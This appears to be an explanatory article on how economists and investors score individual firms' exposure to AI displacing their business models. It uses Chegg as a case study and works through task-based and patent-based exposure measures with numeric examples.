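# Measuring how exposed individual firms are to AI-driven displacement of their business models

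## What it means for AI to displace a business model

Economists, investment strategists and consultants have begun to score individual companies by how likely they are to lose customers, cut prices or earn lower margins because of artificial intelligence. They use different evidence, such as lists of the tasks employees perform, patents, annual reports and share prices. They all aim to measure the risk to a firm's business model, the way it earns money from its customers. This differs from the risk to its employees' jobs, because a firm can automate half of its jobs and keep every customer, or lose most of its customers while its employees' work stays the same.

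Displacement here means a lasting fall in a firm's sales, prices or margins because AI, or a rival using AI, serves the firm's customers better or more cheaply. Chegg, a US homework-help company, is one of the clearest cases so far.

### Chegg

Chegg began by renting out printed textbooks and then moved online. Its main product became a subscription for college students that bundles step-by-step answers to homework problems with grammar and plagiarism checks and an equation solver. The answers draw on an archive of over a hundred million pieces of content, according to Chegg's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US-listed companies file with the securities regulator.

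OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It immediately answered, for free, many of the homework questions that students paid Chegg to answer. On 1 May 2023 Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that the company was gaining new customers more slowly because of ChatGPT, and the next day its shares lost almost half their value.

Chegg's customers left more slowly than its shareholders did. Chegg (2025) reported 2.6 million subscribers in the second quarter of 2025, down 40%, or about 1.7 million, from a year earlier. Its revenue fell from $617.6 million in 2024 to $376.9 million in 2025. That year it announced two rounds of layoffs, covering about 640 people, or 56% of its workforce.

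Chegg's revenue has continued to fall through 2026. Second-quarter revenue was $51.9 million, about half that of a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026), third-quarter revenue was $46.5 million, down 40%, and revenue from Academic Services, the segment that holds the homework subscriptions, fell to $30.0 million from $60.2 million a year earlier. The fourth-quarter forecast would mean another year-over-year fall of nearly half.

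In December 2025, the New York Stock Exchange warned Chegg that its shares had averaged less than a dollar over thirty trading days, which can lead to removal from the exchange. It sent another such notice in July 2026 (Bennett, 2026, *Chegg gets NYSE notice after 30 days below $1.00*). On 3 November, the shares were at $0.68 and the company was worth about $74 million, according to StockStory's *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026).

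Rosensweig said that day that AI had "hit our business hard". The 10-K identifies two causes. The first is that students treat ChatGPT and similar products as "strong alternatives" to specialised services like Chegg. The second is that since August 2024 Google has shown AI-written answers at the top of far more of its search results, so students who would once have clicked through to Chegg get the answer without leaving Google. Chegg sued Google over this in February 2025.

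This account may be biased, because a company in litigation has a reason to stress Google's part, and managers with falling sales have a reason to blame a technology before themselves. Still, the timing fits, and the other outside cause that Chegg's managers mention, a drop of about 2.8 million in US undergraduate enrolment since 2010, is far too slow to explain the loss of two-fifths of subscribers in one year. It is harder to split the loss between ChatGPT and Google. Subscriptions account for nearly all of the $235.4 million fall in Academic Services revenue in 2025, which Chegg's managers attribute mainly to fewer visits to the site. But Chegg's accounts don't distinguish students who ask ChatGPT instead of searching from students who search and stay on Google, since both appear only as missing visits.

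### How AI takes a firm's customers

The general process has an old name in economics. Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1942 of "creative destruction", in which new firms and products continually replace old ones, and Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as its latest wave. For a particular firm, there are at least five ways in which it can happen:

- A general-purpose model replaces the product. Students ask ChatGPT and stop paying for Chegg.
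- Cheaper development lets new rivals in. Chegg's managers warn in the 10-K that AI may make it much easier for new competitors to enter their industry.
- Existing rivals produce the same thing at lower cost. A translation agency whose staff correct machine drafts can underbid one whose staff translate from scratch.
- Customers build the tool themselves. The University of Michigan is developing its own AI tools, and Chegg now lists it as a possible competitor.
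- Customers need fewer paid user accounts. If an AI agent handles the routine tickets and a help desk shrinks from a hundred people to sixty, its owner pays for sixty accounts of the help-desk software, however much the staff like it.

The first route is particularly bad economically for a specialist. As Zeytoon-Nejad notes, an AI system is expensive to develop but costs very little to extend to one more user. OpenAI built general-purpose models, so it can afford to give away homework help as a by-product, while Chegg has to recover the cost of its archive from students.

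Google's AI answers replace some of what Chegg sells, but Google also controls the search engine through which students used to find Chegg, and a firm in that position can lose customers without its product getting any worse. There is some sign that this happened. In its results for the end of 2025, Chegg (2026) reported that more than a million students still used its main homework service and that retention was high. The problem was attracting new students. Because students graduate, a firm like Chegg has to replace a large share of its customers every year to stay the same size, and it shrinks fast when few new students sign up, even if hardly anyone cancels.

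How well a measure works depends on the route of displacement. Scores based on the tasks a firm's own workers do should capture cheaper production by rivals fairly well, but they will mostly miss lost user accounts, which depend on what the customers' workers do. Market share can also miss a decline across a whole market. If every vendor of help-desk software sells 40% fewer accounts, each vendor's share stays the same. Similarly, Chegg could have held its share among homework sites while students left those sites altogether.

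### Exposure, vulnerability, event and failure

Much of the confusion in writing about AI and companies comes from using one word, usually "risk" or "exposure", for four different things.

AI exposure is the extent to which AI can do, or help do, the work that a firm pays for or sells. It does not determine whether the firm gains or loses. Duolingo, for example, is a language-learning app that Chegg's managers name as a competitor to their own language platform. Language models are good at explaining grammar, writing exercises and making conversation, so Duolingo's exposure is about as high as Chegg's. Yet in the third quarter of 2026 its revenue rose 13.7% to $309 million and its daily users rose 29% to 64.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026).

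Duolingo's daily users grew about twice as fast as its revenue, so it took in roughly 12% less per daily user than a year earlier. The chief executive, Luis von Ahn, presents the growth in users as proof that putting teaching quality and user numbers first is working, and that may be the full explanation. But revenue per user would also fall in the early stage of displacement, and one quarter's results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

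Vulnerability is the risk that exposure turns into loss. It depends on what protects the firm from rivals, which economists and investors tend to call defensibility. Protection can come from the difficulty of switching for customers, network effects (a service gains value as more people use it), regulation, or data that rivals lack. Chegg's archive seemed to give it plenty of such data but turned out to be weak protection, presumably because students wanted a correct answer and did not much care whether it came from Chegg's experts. Each year's new students also had no account to give up and had a free alternative on their phones.

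In some scores, slow adoption of AI is the main source of risk. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) proposes an AI Disruption Risk Index that multiplies a firm's AI gap (how far its use of AI falls short of what is feasible in its industry) by the industry's speed of adoption and by the firm's lack of defensibility, so a firm lowers its risk by adopting AI. Chegg was not slow to adopt it. The company announced a partnership with OpenAI in April 2023 and began to roll out an AI-based version of its service that September, but its managers concede that the investment has not drawn as many new students as they expected. Adopting AI helps a firm threatened by a more efficient rival, but it is much less clear that it helps a firm whose customers can get the product free from the company that makes the AI.

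A displacement event is the observable threshold that a study counts as displacement, such as a specified fall in market share within a year. The choice of threshold can move the date of the same displacement by years. Judged by share price, Chegg's displacement came in May 2023. Judged by net loss, its bad year was 2024, when it lost $837.1 million, mostly from writing down goodwill and other assets. The loss shrank to $103.4 million in 2025, which looks like a recovery, but revenue fell steeply that year. The result also depends on whether a study measures the whole firm or its segments. In 2025, revenue fell 43% in Academic Services but only 7% in Chegg Skilling, which sells language and workplace courses.

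Whether AI is displacing the discussion site Reddit's business model depends on the threshold an analyst uses. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that growth for the third quarter of 2026. But visits from search engines were falling by over a million a week in October, and the daily audience that advertisers pay for could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the last quarter of the year. Reddit is booming by revenue, but its loss of search traffic may be the start of a decline like Chegg's.

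Failure means that the firm goes bankrupt or closes. Displacement makes failure more likely but not certain, and many firms fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Chegg has not failed. At the end of September 2026 it held $43.6 million in cash and investments and had no convertible notes (bonds that holders can exchange for shares) outstanding. Its managers run the old homework business for the cash it still produces, and Rosensweig now describes Chegg as moving from homework help to "an employability company" that helps people find internships and jobs. There is little early evidence that the new plan is working. In February the managers forecast double-digit growth for Chegg Skilling in 2026, but its third-quarter revenue was 6% lower than a year earlier.

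### Who scores firms, and how

People make these scores for different purposes. Economists mostly want to test theories, for instance about whether firms with more exposed workforces grow faster or slower. They need a measure that is consistent across thousands of firms, but they can tolerate large errors about any one firm.

Investors care about the particular firm. According to Barr, private equity teams (who buy whole companies, usually to resell them), consultants and corporate strategists have mostly relied on their own judgement and on loose labels for a firm's "AI maturity". His alternative starts by scoring how much of an industry's value AI could capture, and he suggests that an investment committee drop any industry that scores below 5.0. Construction scores 4.26 and investment banking 10.39. A high score is a reason to buy because Barr is looking for firms that an owner could improve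 with AI. Someone looking for firms to avoid could start from nearly the same data and treat a high score as a warning. Barr acknowledges this problem. He writes that a wide gap can signal a large opportunity or an inability to close it, and he measures the gap separately from the chance of closing it.

Lenders care mainly about being repaid. Chegg's shareholders have lost most of their money since 2023, while its noteholders did far better, though some sold their notes back to the company at a discount. A score that flagged Chegg as doomed in 2023 would have been an excellent warning for shareholders but close to a false alarm for noteholders. Boards of directors need to know which of their products are in danger and how long they have. From February to October 2025, Chegg's board considered selling the company or taking it private, but chose to carry on alone with a different business.

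Whoever the score is for, the analyst collects raw data on firms, chooses the traits that seem to matter, and builds a composite index, which is a single score made by rescaling several indicators and combining them by a stated rule. An index only ranks firms, so a score of 80 out of 100 does not mean an 80% chance of displacement. To get a probability, the analyst has to estimate something like a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a firm not yet displaced will be displaced. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, about five of every hundred firms not yet displaced would be displaced in the next twelve months.

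Every step of the measurement requires judgement. Working from the same annual report in 2022, an analyst who counted Chegg's archive as protection would have ranked the company as fairly safe, while one who counted the yearly turnover of its students would have ranked it among the least safe. The last step, comparing the stated probabilities with what happened to the firms, is how to find out which analyst has the better method. That comparison takes many firms and many years, and ChatGPT has been on the market for four years.

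## Scoring a firm from the tasks its workers do

Most measures of a firm's AI exposure start from its employees' jobs. Outsiders cannot easily see how much of a company's work AI could do, but employees list their job titles on LinkedIn, and a US government database describes what people in each occupation do. Economists combine the two to score thousands of companies on one scale.

### From tasks to a firm

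The database, O\*NET, describes 923 occupations through 19,265 tasks, most of them a single sentence long. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that many later studies apply to these tasks. A task is directly exposed if a worker with access to a large language model could finish it in half the time with no loss of quality. It is indirectly exposed if the model alone would not be enough but software built on it would. All other tasks are unexposed.

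*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply this test to every task. The model labelled 14% of tasks as directly exposed, including adjusting a telemarketer's sales script, and another 22% as indirectly exposed. A paralegal's research into the facts and law of a case is indirectly exposed because the model needs extra software to fetch current records. Connecting an air conditioner to its power source is unexposed.

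To score an occupation, the analyst takes the share of its tasks that are directly exposed and adds half the share that are exposed only with added software. The half is a convention, a discount for software that somebody still has to build, and Eisfeldt and colleagues got similar results with other discounts. The firm's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by how many people it employs in each:

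firm score = Σ s × (D + ½A)

Here s is an occupation's share of the firm's staff, D is the share of the occupation's tasks that are directly exposed, A is the share exposed only with added software, and Σ is the sum over all the firm's occupations. The following example uses an invented translation agency with 100 employees.

| Occupation | Share of staff (s) | Directly exposed (D) | Exposed with added software (A) | Occupation score | Contribution to firm score |
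|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Project managers | 20% | 30% | 30% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Sales staff | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Whole agency | 100% | | | | 0.50 |

Some researchers weight by pay instead of headcount. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish* (2026), which studies Canadian firms, uses each occupation's share of payroll. If the agency pays translators $40,000 a year, project managers $50,000 and sales staff $80,000, its score falls from 0.50 to 0.46, because the well-paid sales staff count for more. For many companies the score would rise instead, since better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed.

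Studies also differ in how they average the tasks within an occupation. Eisfeldt and colleagues start by giving every task the same weight. According to *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026), Eloundou and colleagues weight tasks by whether they are central to the job, while others weight them by how often workers do them or by a language model's estimate of how long they take.

A bigger weakness is that the score covers only the firm's own staff. If the agency sends its translations to freelancers and employs only project managers and sales staff, its score drops to 0.35, although the agency still sells the same service.

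### Exposed firms after the release of ChatGPT

Eisfeldt and colleagues built their scores to find out what investors thought generative AI would do to companies. They took the number of people in each occupation at each firm from Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from LinkedIn and other online profiles. The counts date from March 2022, so firms could not yet have changed their staffing in response to ChatGPT.

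The average score across 2,518 listed US firms was about 0.35. Most firms have similar scores, with the 10th percentile at 0.27 and the 90th at 0.44. Among the hundred largest companies, IBM scored highest at 0.49 and Starbucks lowest at 0.12. Industry accounts for only 31% of the differences between firms, so the score does more than identify white-collar sectors.

They then sorted the firms into five groups by score and tracked a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed group and bet against the least exposed. From 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 14 December, the portfolio gained 0.44% a day after adjusting for market movements, or almost 5% over eleven trading days. The gap between the two groups was not significant just before or just after those two weeks, and the gain did not reverse later. The portfolio also rose in early March 2023, shortly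 before the release of GPT-4.

The gain was about as large when Eisfeldt and colleagues left out the information and professional services sectors, and when they compared firms only with others in their own industry. It shrank only modestly when they controlled for four measures of whether a firm's products use or support AI. These results suggest that the score isn't simply picking out technology companies, which investors were keen to buy.

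The result is weaker as a ranking of individual firms. The least exposed group lost 0.23% a day against the market and the most exposed gained 0.21%, so slightly more than half of the gap came from the least exposed firms' losses. Returns did not rise steadily with exposure, since the fourth of the five groups did worse than the third. Across individual firms, exposure explained about 5% of the variation in returns over the period. A low figure is normal because share prices are noisy over two weeks, but the score still gives an investor little help in choosing between two companies.

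### Core tasks, data and profits

Investors might have favoured exposed firms because AI could replace some of their workers and cut the wage bill, or because it could make the workers more productive and let the firm expand. To separate these explanations, Eisfeldt and colleagues used O\*NET's distinction between core tasks, which are central to an occupation, and supplemental tasks, which are not. For example, correcting errors is a core task for a proofreader, while preparing maintenance manuals is a supplemental task for an architect, who could use the time AI saves to win more contracts.

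On average, 77% of an occupation's exposure comes from core tasks. Eisfeldt and colleagues expected employers to want fewer people in jobs with exposed core tasks, and job advertisements from January 2022 to August 2023 were consistent with this. After ChatGPT came out, advertisements fell by about 8% for an occupation one standard deviation (21 percentage points) more exposed than another. The fall was 74% larger where all the exposure came from core tasks, but advertisements rose where all of it came from supplemental tasks.

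The same pattern held for firms. A firm one standard deviation (about 8 percentage points) more exposed cut its advertisements for highly exposed jobs by 11%, and the effect was more than twice as large if its exposure came only from core tasks. Actual employment in those jobs fell much less, by about 0.6%, which would fit with firms mostly stopping hiring instead of laying people off.

The decline may have begun before ChatGPT's release, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds using Eloundou and colleagues' scores. If so, a comparison of the months before and after November 2022 will overstate ChatGPT's effect. An earlier decline doesn't so easily explain why advertisements rose for jobs exposed only through supplemental tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, which covers 2010 to 2023, finds that the spread of exposure across tasks also matters. Higher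 average exposure lowers demand for an occupation, but by less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can shift their effort to the others.

Investors seem to have expected savings on labour. Exposure through core tasks alone raised share prices about 75% more than exposure in general did. Analysts also raised their forecasts of 2023 earnings per share by 2.6% for each standard deviation of exposure.

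Actual profits also rose with exposure. Eisfeldt and colleagues measured gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what a firm sells) as a share of total assets, in quarterly accounts up to the third quarter of 2024. It rose by 0.13 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, a small gain against an average of 5.8%. Revenue did not change significantly with exposure, but it should have fallen if high scores had identified firms that were losing customers.

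The share-price gains were larger for firms with more data of their own. To measure this, Eisfeldt and colleagues had a language model rate the business description in each firm's 10-K from 0 to 3 for evidence of useful data. As a separate measure, they estimated the share of the firm's employees in data-management jobs. They argue that this data is specific to the firm, which makes it harder for new entrants to compete the gains away.

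Chegg is a reason to be careful with that argument, since a model reading its 10-K would presumably rate its archive highly. Data can help a firm automate its own work without giving customers a reason to stay, and a measure that counts all data together can't separate those two benefits.

### How far to trust the labels

*Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) applied the original occupation scores to a much larger sample, 7,894 listed US firms, also using workforce data from Revelio Labs. At the average firm, language models alone could speed up about 17% of workers' tasks. The figure rises to 47% if tasks that need added software are given the usual half weight, and to 77% if they count in full. Larger firms, technology firms and firms with more AI-skilled employees scored higher.

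Changing the assumption about software changes the average firm's exposure by 60 percentage points, while the gap between firms at the 10th and 90th percentiles was only 17 points in Eisfeldt and colleagues' data. An exposure figure is therefore of little use unless its assumption about software is stated. Even with the same formula, average exposure is 0.47 in one study and about 0.35 in the other. The two studies use different labels and samples of firms, and it isn't clear which difference matters more.

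The labels are partly a matter of judgement. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) had eight language models score the same tasks and found only moderate agreement on the level of exposure. On the most disputed tasks, about half the models gave scores near zero and the other half gave high ones, usually because they differed on whether the task needed a human or a physical presence. The answer to that question could change the score of a bank or an insurer a good deal, because many of their tasks involve dealing with customers.

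Different measures also agree less about non-physical work than their overall correlations suggest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Its scores correlate at about 0.91 to 0.92 with those of Eloundou and colleagues across all occupations, but at 0.38 to 0.43 when both measures leave out physical tasks. Much of the overall agreement comes from separating desk work from manual work, a distinction that is obvious without an index. The scores are therefore less reliable for comparing two software companies or two banks than for comparing a bank with a restaurant chain.

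The scores also go out of date. The labels reflect what language models could do in early 2023, as *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out, and models have improved a great deal since. In the public-sector study, older models gave task scores about 0.1 lower than their successors. In the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), a conference talk, Schubert warned that any such estimates are "almost immediately out of date".

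Firms also change the work they hire for. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) tracks the tasks in job advertisements and finds that average exposure has fallen, mainly in the occupations that were most exposed initially. A firm that has already stopped hiring for its exposed roles will score lower than it did in 2022, which could easily look like a sign of safety.

### Two firms with the same score

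Even with better labels, the score would not measure displacement. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and warn that technical feasibility does not guarantee any particular outcome. A firm's score is also ambiguous because its employees may be doing the work that customers pay for or the work of running the business.

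An invented insurer has 1,000 employees. Claims handlers make up 40% of the staff and score 0.50, customer-service agents make up 30% and score 0.65, and underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, make up 30% and score 0.35. The insurer's score is 0.50, the same as the translation agency's.

In the Atlanta Fed talk, Schubert said a firm's exposure can be roughly valued by multiplying its wage bill by the share of exposed tasks and by the 50% saving in the definition. With the salaries above, the agency's payroll is $5 million, so AI could save it $1.25 million a year. If the insurer's payroll is $60 million, AI could save it $15 million a year.

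Suppose the agency has revenue of $8 million and a profit of $1 million. If its prices held, the saving on wages would more than double its profit. But the agency sells translation, and its customers can use the same language models. If they demand a 25% discount, revenue falls by $2 million, and profit drops to $250,000 even after the full saving on wages. Customers who are satisfied with machine translation may stop paying the agency altogether. It could lose all $8 million of its revenue, but the most it can save on staff is its $5 million payroll.

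The insurer's customers pay for a promise to cover their losses, which a language model cannot make. Claims handling is overhead. If rival insurers make the same savings, competition may force the insurer to pass them on by cutting prices 2.5% on its $600 million of premiums, which would leave its profit the same as before. The insurer could still lose business to a rival whose AI predicts losses more accurately, but the insurer's task score wouldn't measure that risk either.

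Real companies with similar scores can also be in very different positions. In Eisfeldt and colleagues' list, Nvidia scores 0.47 and S&P Global 0.45. Nvidia makes the chips that run AI, and its market value more than doubled from the start of 2023 to September. S&P Global sells credit ratings and financial data. An investor can infer from the similar scores that both companies employ many people who work at computers.

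Share prices in December 2022 contain a few hints of firms in the agency's position. In the first version of their paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) reported that finance and transport companies lost value overall in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, while publishing and computing companies gained. Within finance, the more exposed firms did much better than the less exposed ones. It was as if investors expected AI to hurt the industry but help the firms best able to use it.

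In some other industries the more exposed firms did worse, most clearly in real estate and leasing, but also in food manufacturing and "other information services". Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that cheaper production may let new firms displace existing ones, especially if start-ups can adopt AI faster. That is plausible for estate agents, but it is hard to believe that within two weeks investors foresaw AI start-ups displacing food manufacturers. Some of these comparisons also rest on as few as ten firms, so at least part of the pattern is probably chance.

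The task method can get closer to displacement if it looks at what customers do instead of what employees do. In the same Atlanta Fed talk, Schubert described such a study, which he did with Michael Blank and Miao Ben Zhang. They listed what people do on each website, scored whether a chatbot could do it instead, and found that about 11% of US households' browsing time went to highly exposed sites. Households that spent more time on exposed sites were also more likely to start using ChatGPT, so the score predicted what people did as well as what a chatbot could do. A site that sells homework answers would presumably rank near the top, whatever tasks its own staff do. This works for companies that serve their customers through a website. For other companies, evidence about what they sell has to come from sources such as their patents and annual reports.

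## Scoring a firm from patents and company filings

A firm may be about to lose business if the products and technology described in its annual report are close to the recent inventions described in other firms' patents. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2024; latest version May 2026) turns this idea into a score, called Innovation Displacement Exposure (IDE), for US-listed companies that file a 10-K.

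Unlike a task score, IDE doesn't drop when a translation company sends its work to freelancers, because the 10-K still describes a translation business.

### From text to a score

Kakhbod and colleagues build the score for each firm and year in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, summarises the abstracts of the patents each firm received in a year. Five years of summaries, joined together, describe the firm's recent inventions.
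2. The same model reads the firm's 10-Ks for those five years and lists the technologies they mention. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, splits the list into process technologies, which the firm uses internally, and product technologies, which it sells.
3. An embedding model converts each description into a vector, which here is a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts about similar things get similar vectors.
4. A program compares the firm's two technology vectors with the invention vector of every other firm, multiplies each similarity by the value of the other firm's patents, and adds up the results.

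The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

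Suppose each vector had only three numbers. The translation company's product vector is (3, 4, 0), and a language-software firm's invention vector is (4, 3, 0). The numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. For a packaging-machine maker with the invention vector (0, 3, 4), the similarity is 12/25 = 0.48.

The patent values come from *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, which infers a patent's value to its owner from the stock market's response to news about it. Kakhbod and colleagues divide the total value of a company's patents by its assets so that large companies don't dominate. If the software firm's patents are worth 10% of its assets and the machine maker's are worth 30%, the product score is calculated as follows.

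| Other firm | Cosine similarity | Patent value / assets | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language software | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| Packaging machines | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.144 |
| Total | | | 0.240 |

The machine maker is a much less likely threat to the translation company than the software firm is, but it adds more to the company's score. In the real data, the score sums over every listed firm with recent patents, so a high score can come from one firm that poses a serious threat or from many valuable inventions that are only loosely related to the scored firm's business.

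### Losing customers and paying higher costs

Kakhbod and colleagues separate products from processes because their economic model contains two ways for other firms' inventions to reduce a firm's profits.

In the product channel, a rival improves its product and customers move to it. With total spending in the market held fixed, the percentage fall in the firm's profit is approximately

(θ − 1) × Σ (rival's market share × rival's improvement in quality)

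Here θ measures how readily customers switch between products, and the sum runs over all rivals. If θ is 3 and a rival with 20% of the market improves its quality by 10%, the firm loses about 2 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 4% of its profit. The assumption of fixed spending fits cases like Chegg's poorly, because students could leave the market and pay nobody.

The process channel works through costs. Steelmakers, for example, can use different processes to smelt iron ore or melt scrap. When other firms get better at a process, they hire more people who specialise in it, which raises wages and costs for everyone who depends on that process. This may well describe companies competing for machine-learning engineers. But the effect on wages seems to be the opposite when AI does translators' work. That should make translators cheaper to hire and hurt translation companies by lowering their prices.

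The process and product scores have a correlation of 0.99 across all firms and years, and about 0.82 after removing differences between sectors and years. Some of this correlation arises because both descriptions come from the same 10-K. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore combine the scores into one composite, which is in effect their average. The gap between a firm's two scores has no detectable relation to its later profits, so an investor can't use IDE to tell whether a firm is about to lose customers or face higher costs.

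The score also leaves out θ. It measures how close and how valuable other firms' inventions are, but not whether customers can easily switch, so it reflects exposure to other firms' technology without accounting for defensibility.

### What happened to exposed firms

Kakhbod and colleagues scored 8,702 firms between 1997 and 2019 and checked how their gross profits changed over the next one to five years. Their regressions use fixed effects to compare firms within the same sector and year and to remove lasting differences between narrower industries. They also control for the firm's current profit and profitability, its workforce and capital, the value of its own patents, and the recent sales growth of firms with similar products. Without that last control, a firm in a shrinking market could appear to have been harmed by other firms' inventions.

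They report that one standard deviation more exposure goes with profit growth about 11 log points lower after one year and 29 log points lower after five, meaning profits about 10% and 25% below those of an otherwise similar firm. Average profit growth in the sample was 3.3% over one year and 15.3% over five, so profits at a firm one standard deviation above average exposure would typically have fallen.

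A standard deviation is a very large difference, though. The score varies a lot from year to year, and in any one year the middle half of firms in a typical industry spans only about 0.23 standard deviations. The last column below rescales the five-year results to that gap, which is closer to the difference an investor would see between two companies in the same industry.

| Outcome | One standard deviation, after 1 year | One standard deviation, after 5 years | Typical gap within an industry, after 5 years |
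|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | −10% | −25% | −6% |
| Revenue | −11% | −27% | −7% |
| Market share | −10% | −27% | −7% |
| Employment | −7% | −21% | −5% |
| Physical capital | −14% | −36% | −10% |
| Intangible capital | −10% | −31% | −8% |

A 6% difference in profit after five years is useful across a portfolio of hundreds of companies, but of little use for judging any one of them.

Firms with high IDE lost revenue and market share, which is the best evidence that IDE is related to displacement. Task exposure, by contrast, was associated with slightly higher profits and no significant change in revenue in Eisfeldt and colleagues' data. Industry-level results are also consistent with displacement. In more exposed industries, productivity grew no faster on average, but the gap between the fastest- and slowest-growing firms was wider, so business seems to have moved from some firms to others.

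This evidence doesn't prove that other firms' inventions caused the losses. The long-run figures also depend on which firms survive, since a company that closes or is sold has no profits to compare five years later.

When Kakhbod and colleagues counted every innovator equally, whatever its patents were worth, the five-year effect fell to about 40% of its original size. When they counted only the innovators closest to each firm, with similarities at least two standard deviations above the average, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with profits only about 5% lower after five years. They take this to mean that the risk isn't confined to the closest innovators. The result is still awkward for a measure of displacement, because one would expect a firm's nearest technological rivals to do most of the damage. It also makes it hard to trace a high score to the rival responsible.

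Scores lose their predictive power quickly. A three-year-old score predicts profits only about 3% lower over the following year, and a five-year-old score has no reliable relation to profits. Kakhbod and colleagues take this decay as a sign that the language models did not use knowledge of later events in their summaries, a risk for any score that a model produces after the fact.

### Kodak, Procter & Gamble and Cisco

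The paper's case studies mostly support its measure. Kodak's film business collapsed as photography became digital. The company ranked at about the 81st percentile of consumer-goods firms in 1997–2000 and in the high 80s in 2009–2012, the years leading up to its bankruptcy. Ford rose from about the 39th percentile of carmakers to the 68th as electric vehicles spread, while Tesla was still at the 39th in 2017–2019.

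But Procter & Gamble is in the same industry group as Kodak, and it ranked between about the 81st and 90th percentiles in most periods from 1997 to 2019. It remains one of the largest consumer-goods companies in the world. Anyone using IDE to predict which consumer-goods company would fail next could barely have told the two apart. Procter & Gamble was presumably protected because people kept buying the same brands of detergent, while digital cameras removed the need for Kodak's film.

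The score erred in the opposite direction for Cisco, which makes network equipment. Cisco's share of the market for Ethernet switches fell from about 62% in 2013 to 55% in 2017, as competitors sold software-based alternatives. Its score ranked below the middle of its sector throughout, and by 2017–2019 it had dropped to about the 21st percentile. Kakhbod and colleagues attribute the drop to Cisco's own move towards software and subscriptions. They may be right, but a score that falls while a company is losing market share is still a poor warning.

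### Two older measures

Economists already had ways to measure related risks from the same kinds of documents. Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips compare the product descriptions in companies' 10-Ks and add up each firm's similarities to all the others to measure how crowded its market is. Song Ma measures technological obsolescence by the decline in outside citations to a firm's patent base.

Kakhbod and colleagues found that product similarity alone did not predict profits once IDE was in the regression, but IDE's negative effect was larger where products were more similar. In a market of average crowdedness, a one-standard-deviation increase in IDE was associated with profits about 28% lower after five years, compared with about 31% lower in a market one standard deviation more crowded. A plausible reason is that a firm with many close competitors has little room to defend its margins.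 This interaction is the closest the study comes to accounting for defensibility, and its effect is small.

Ma's measure covers only firms with patents, about 30% of the sample. Among those firms, IDE predicted lower profits about as strongly whether or not the regression included Ma's measure, which added almost nothing beyond the first year. The comparison favours IDE, although Ma was asking a different question. A firm's own patents can remain relevant while somebody else invents a better way to serve its customers.

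Kogan, Li and Papanikolaou (2025) reported in an earlier version of the IDE paper that the link to lower profits was stronger for firms that don't innovate themselves. That would be bad news for many service companies, which own few patents and sell work that language models can do.

### Rivals with no patents and no share price

Kakhbod and colleagues acknowledge that IDE misses methods kept as trade secrets, new unpatented business models, designs under copyright or trademark, and innovations by unlisted firms.

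OpenAI was a private company when it released ChatGPT, so it had no share price from which to value its patents and would have added nothing to Chegg's score. AI companies also keep much of what they know about training models secret. Part of the damage to Chegg came from OpenAI offering ChatGPT for free, a business decision that would not appear in a patent.

Listed companies can partly stand in for the missing ones. Google and Microsoft both patent work on language technology, so IDE for a homework company might have risen before 2022 even without OpenAI in the data. The signal could still arrive late, because the measure counts only granted patents, and a patent is often granted two years or more after the application.

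The industry rankings raise a similar doubt. Healthcare, business equipment and machinery, where firms patent heavily, have the highest average scores. Personal and business services and publishing rank near the middle, although language models can do much of the work those industries sell. The highest and lowest industry averages differ by only about a third of a standard deviation, so the ranking is weak evidence for or against the measure.

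The sample also ends in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. Most of the displacement in it came from technologies such as the internet, digital imaging and cloud computing. Those losses built up over five years, whereas Chegg lost two-fifths of its subscribers in one year. IDE may also work for generative AI, but the published results can't establish that.

### What companies write about AI

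Annual reports also contain managers' own opinions of the threat. Every 10-K has a "Risk Factors" section, in which the company must describe the most significant risks to its business. Managers ought to know more about their customers than outside researchers working from a database, and they can be sued if they omit something important.

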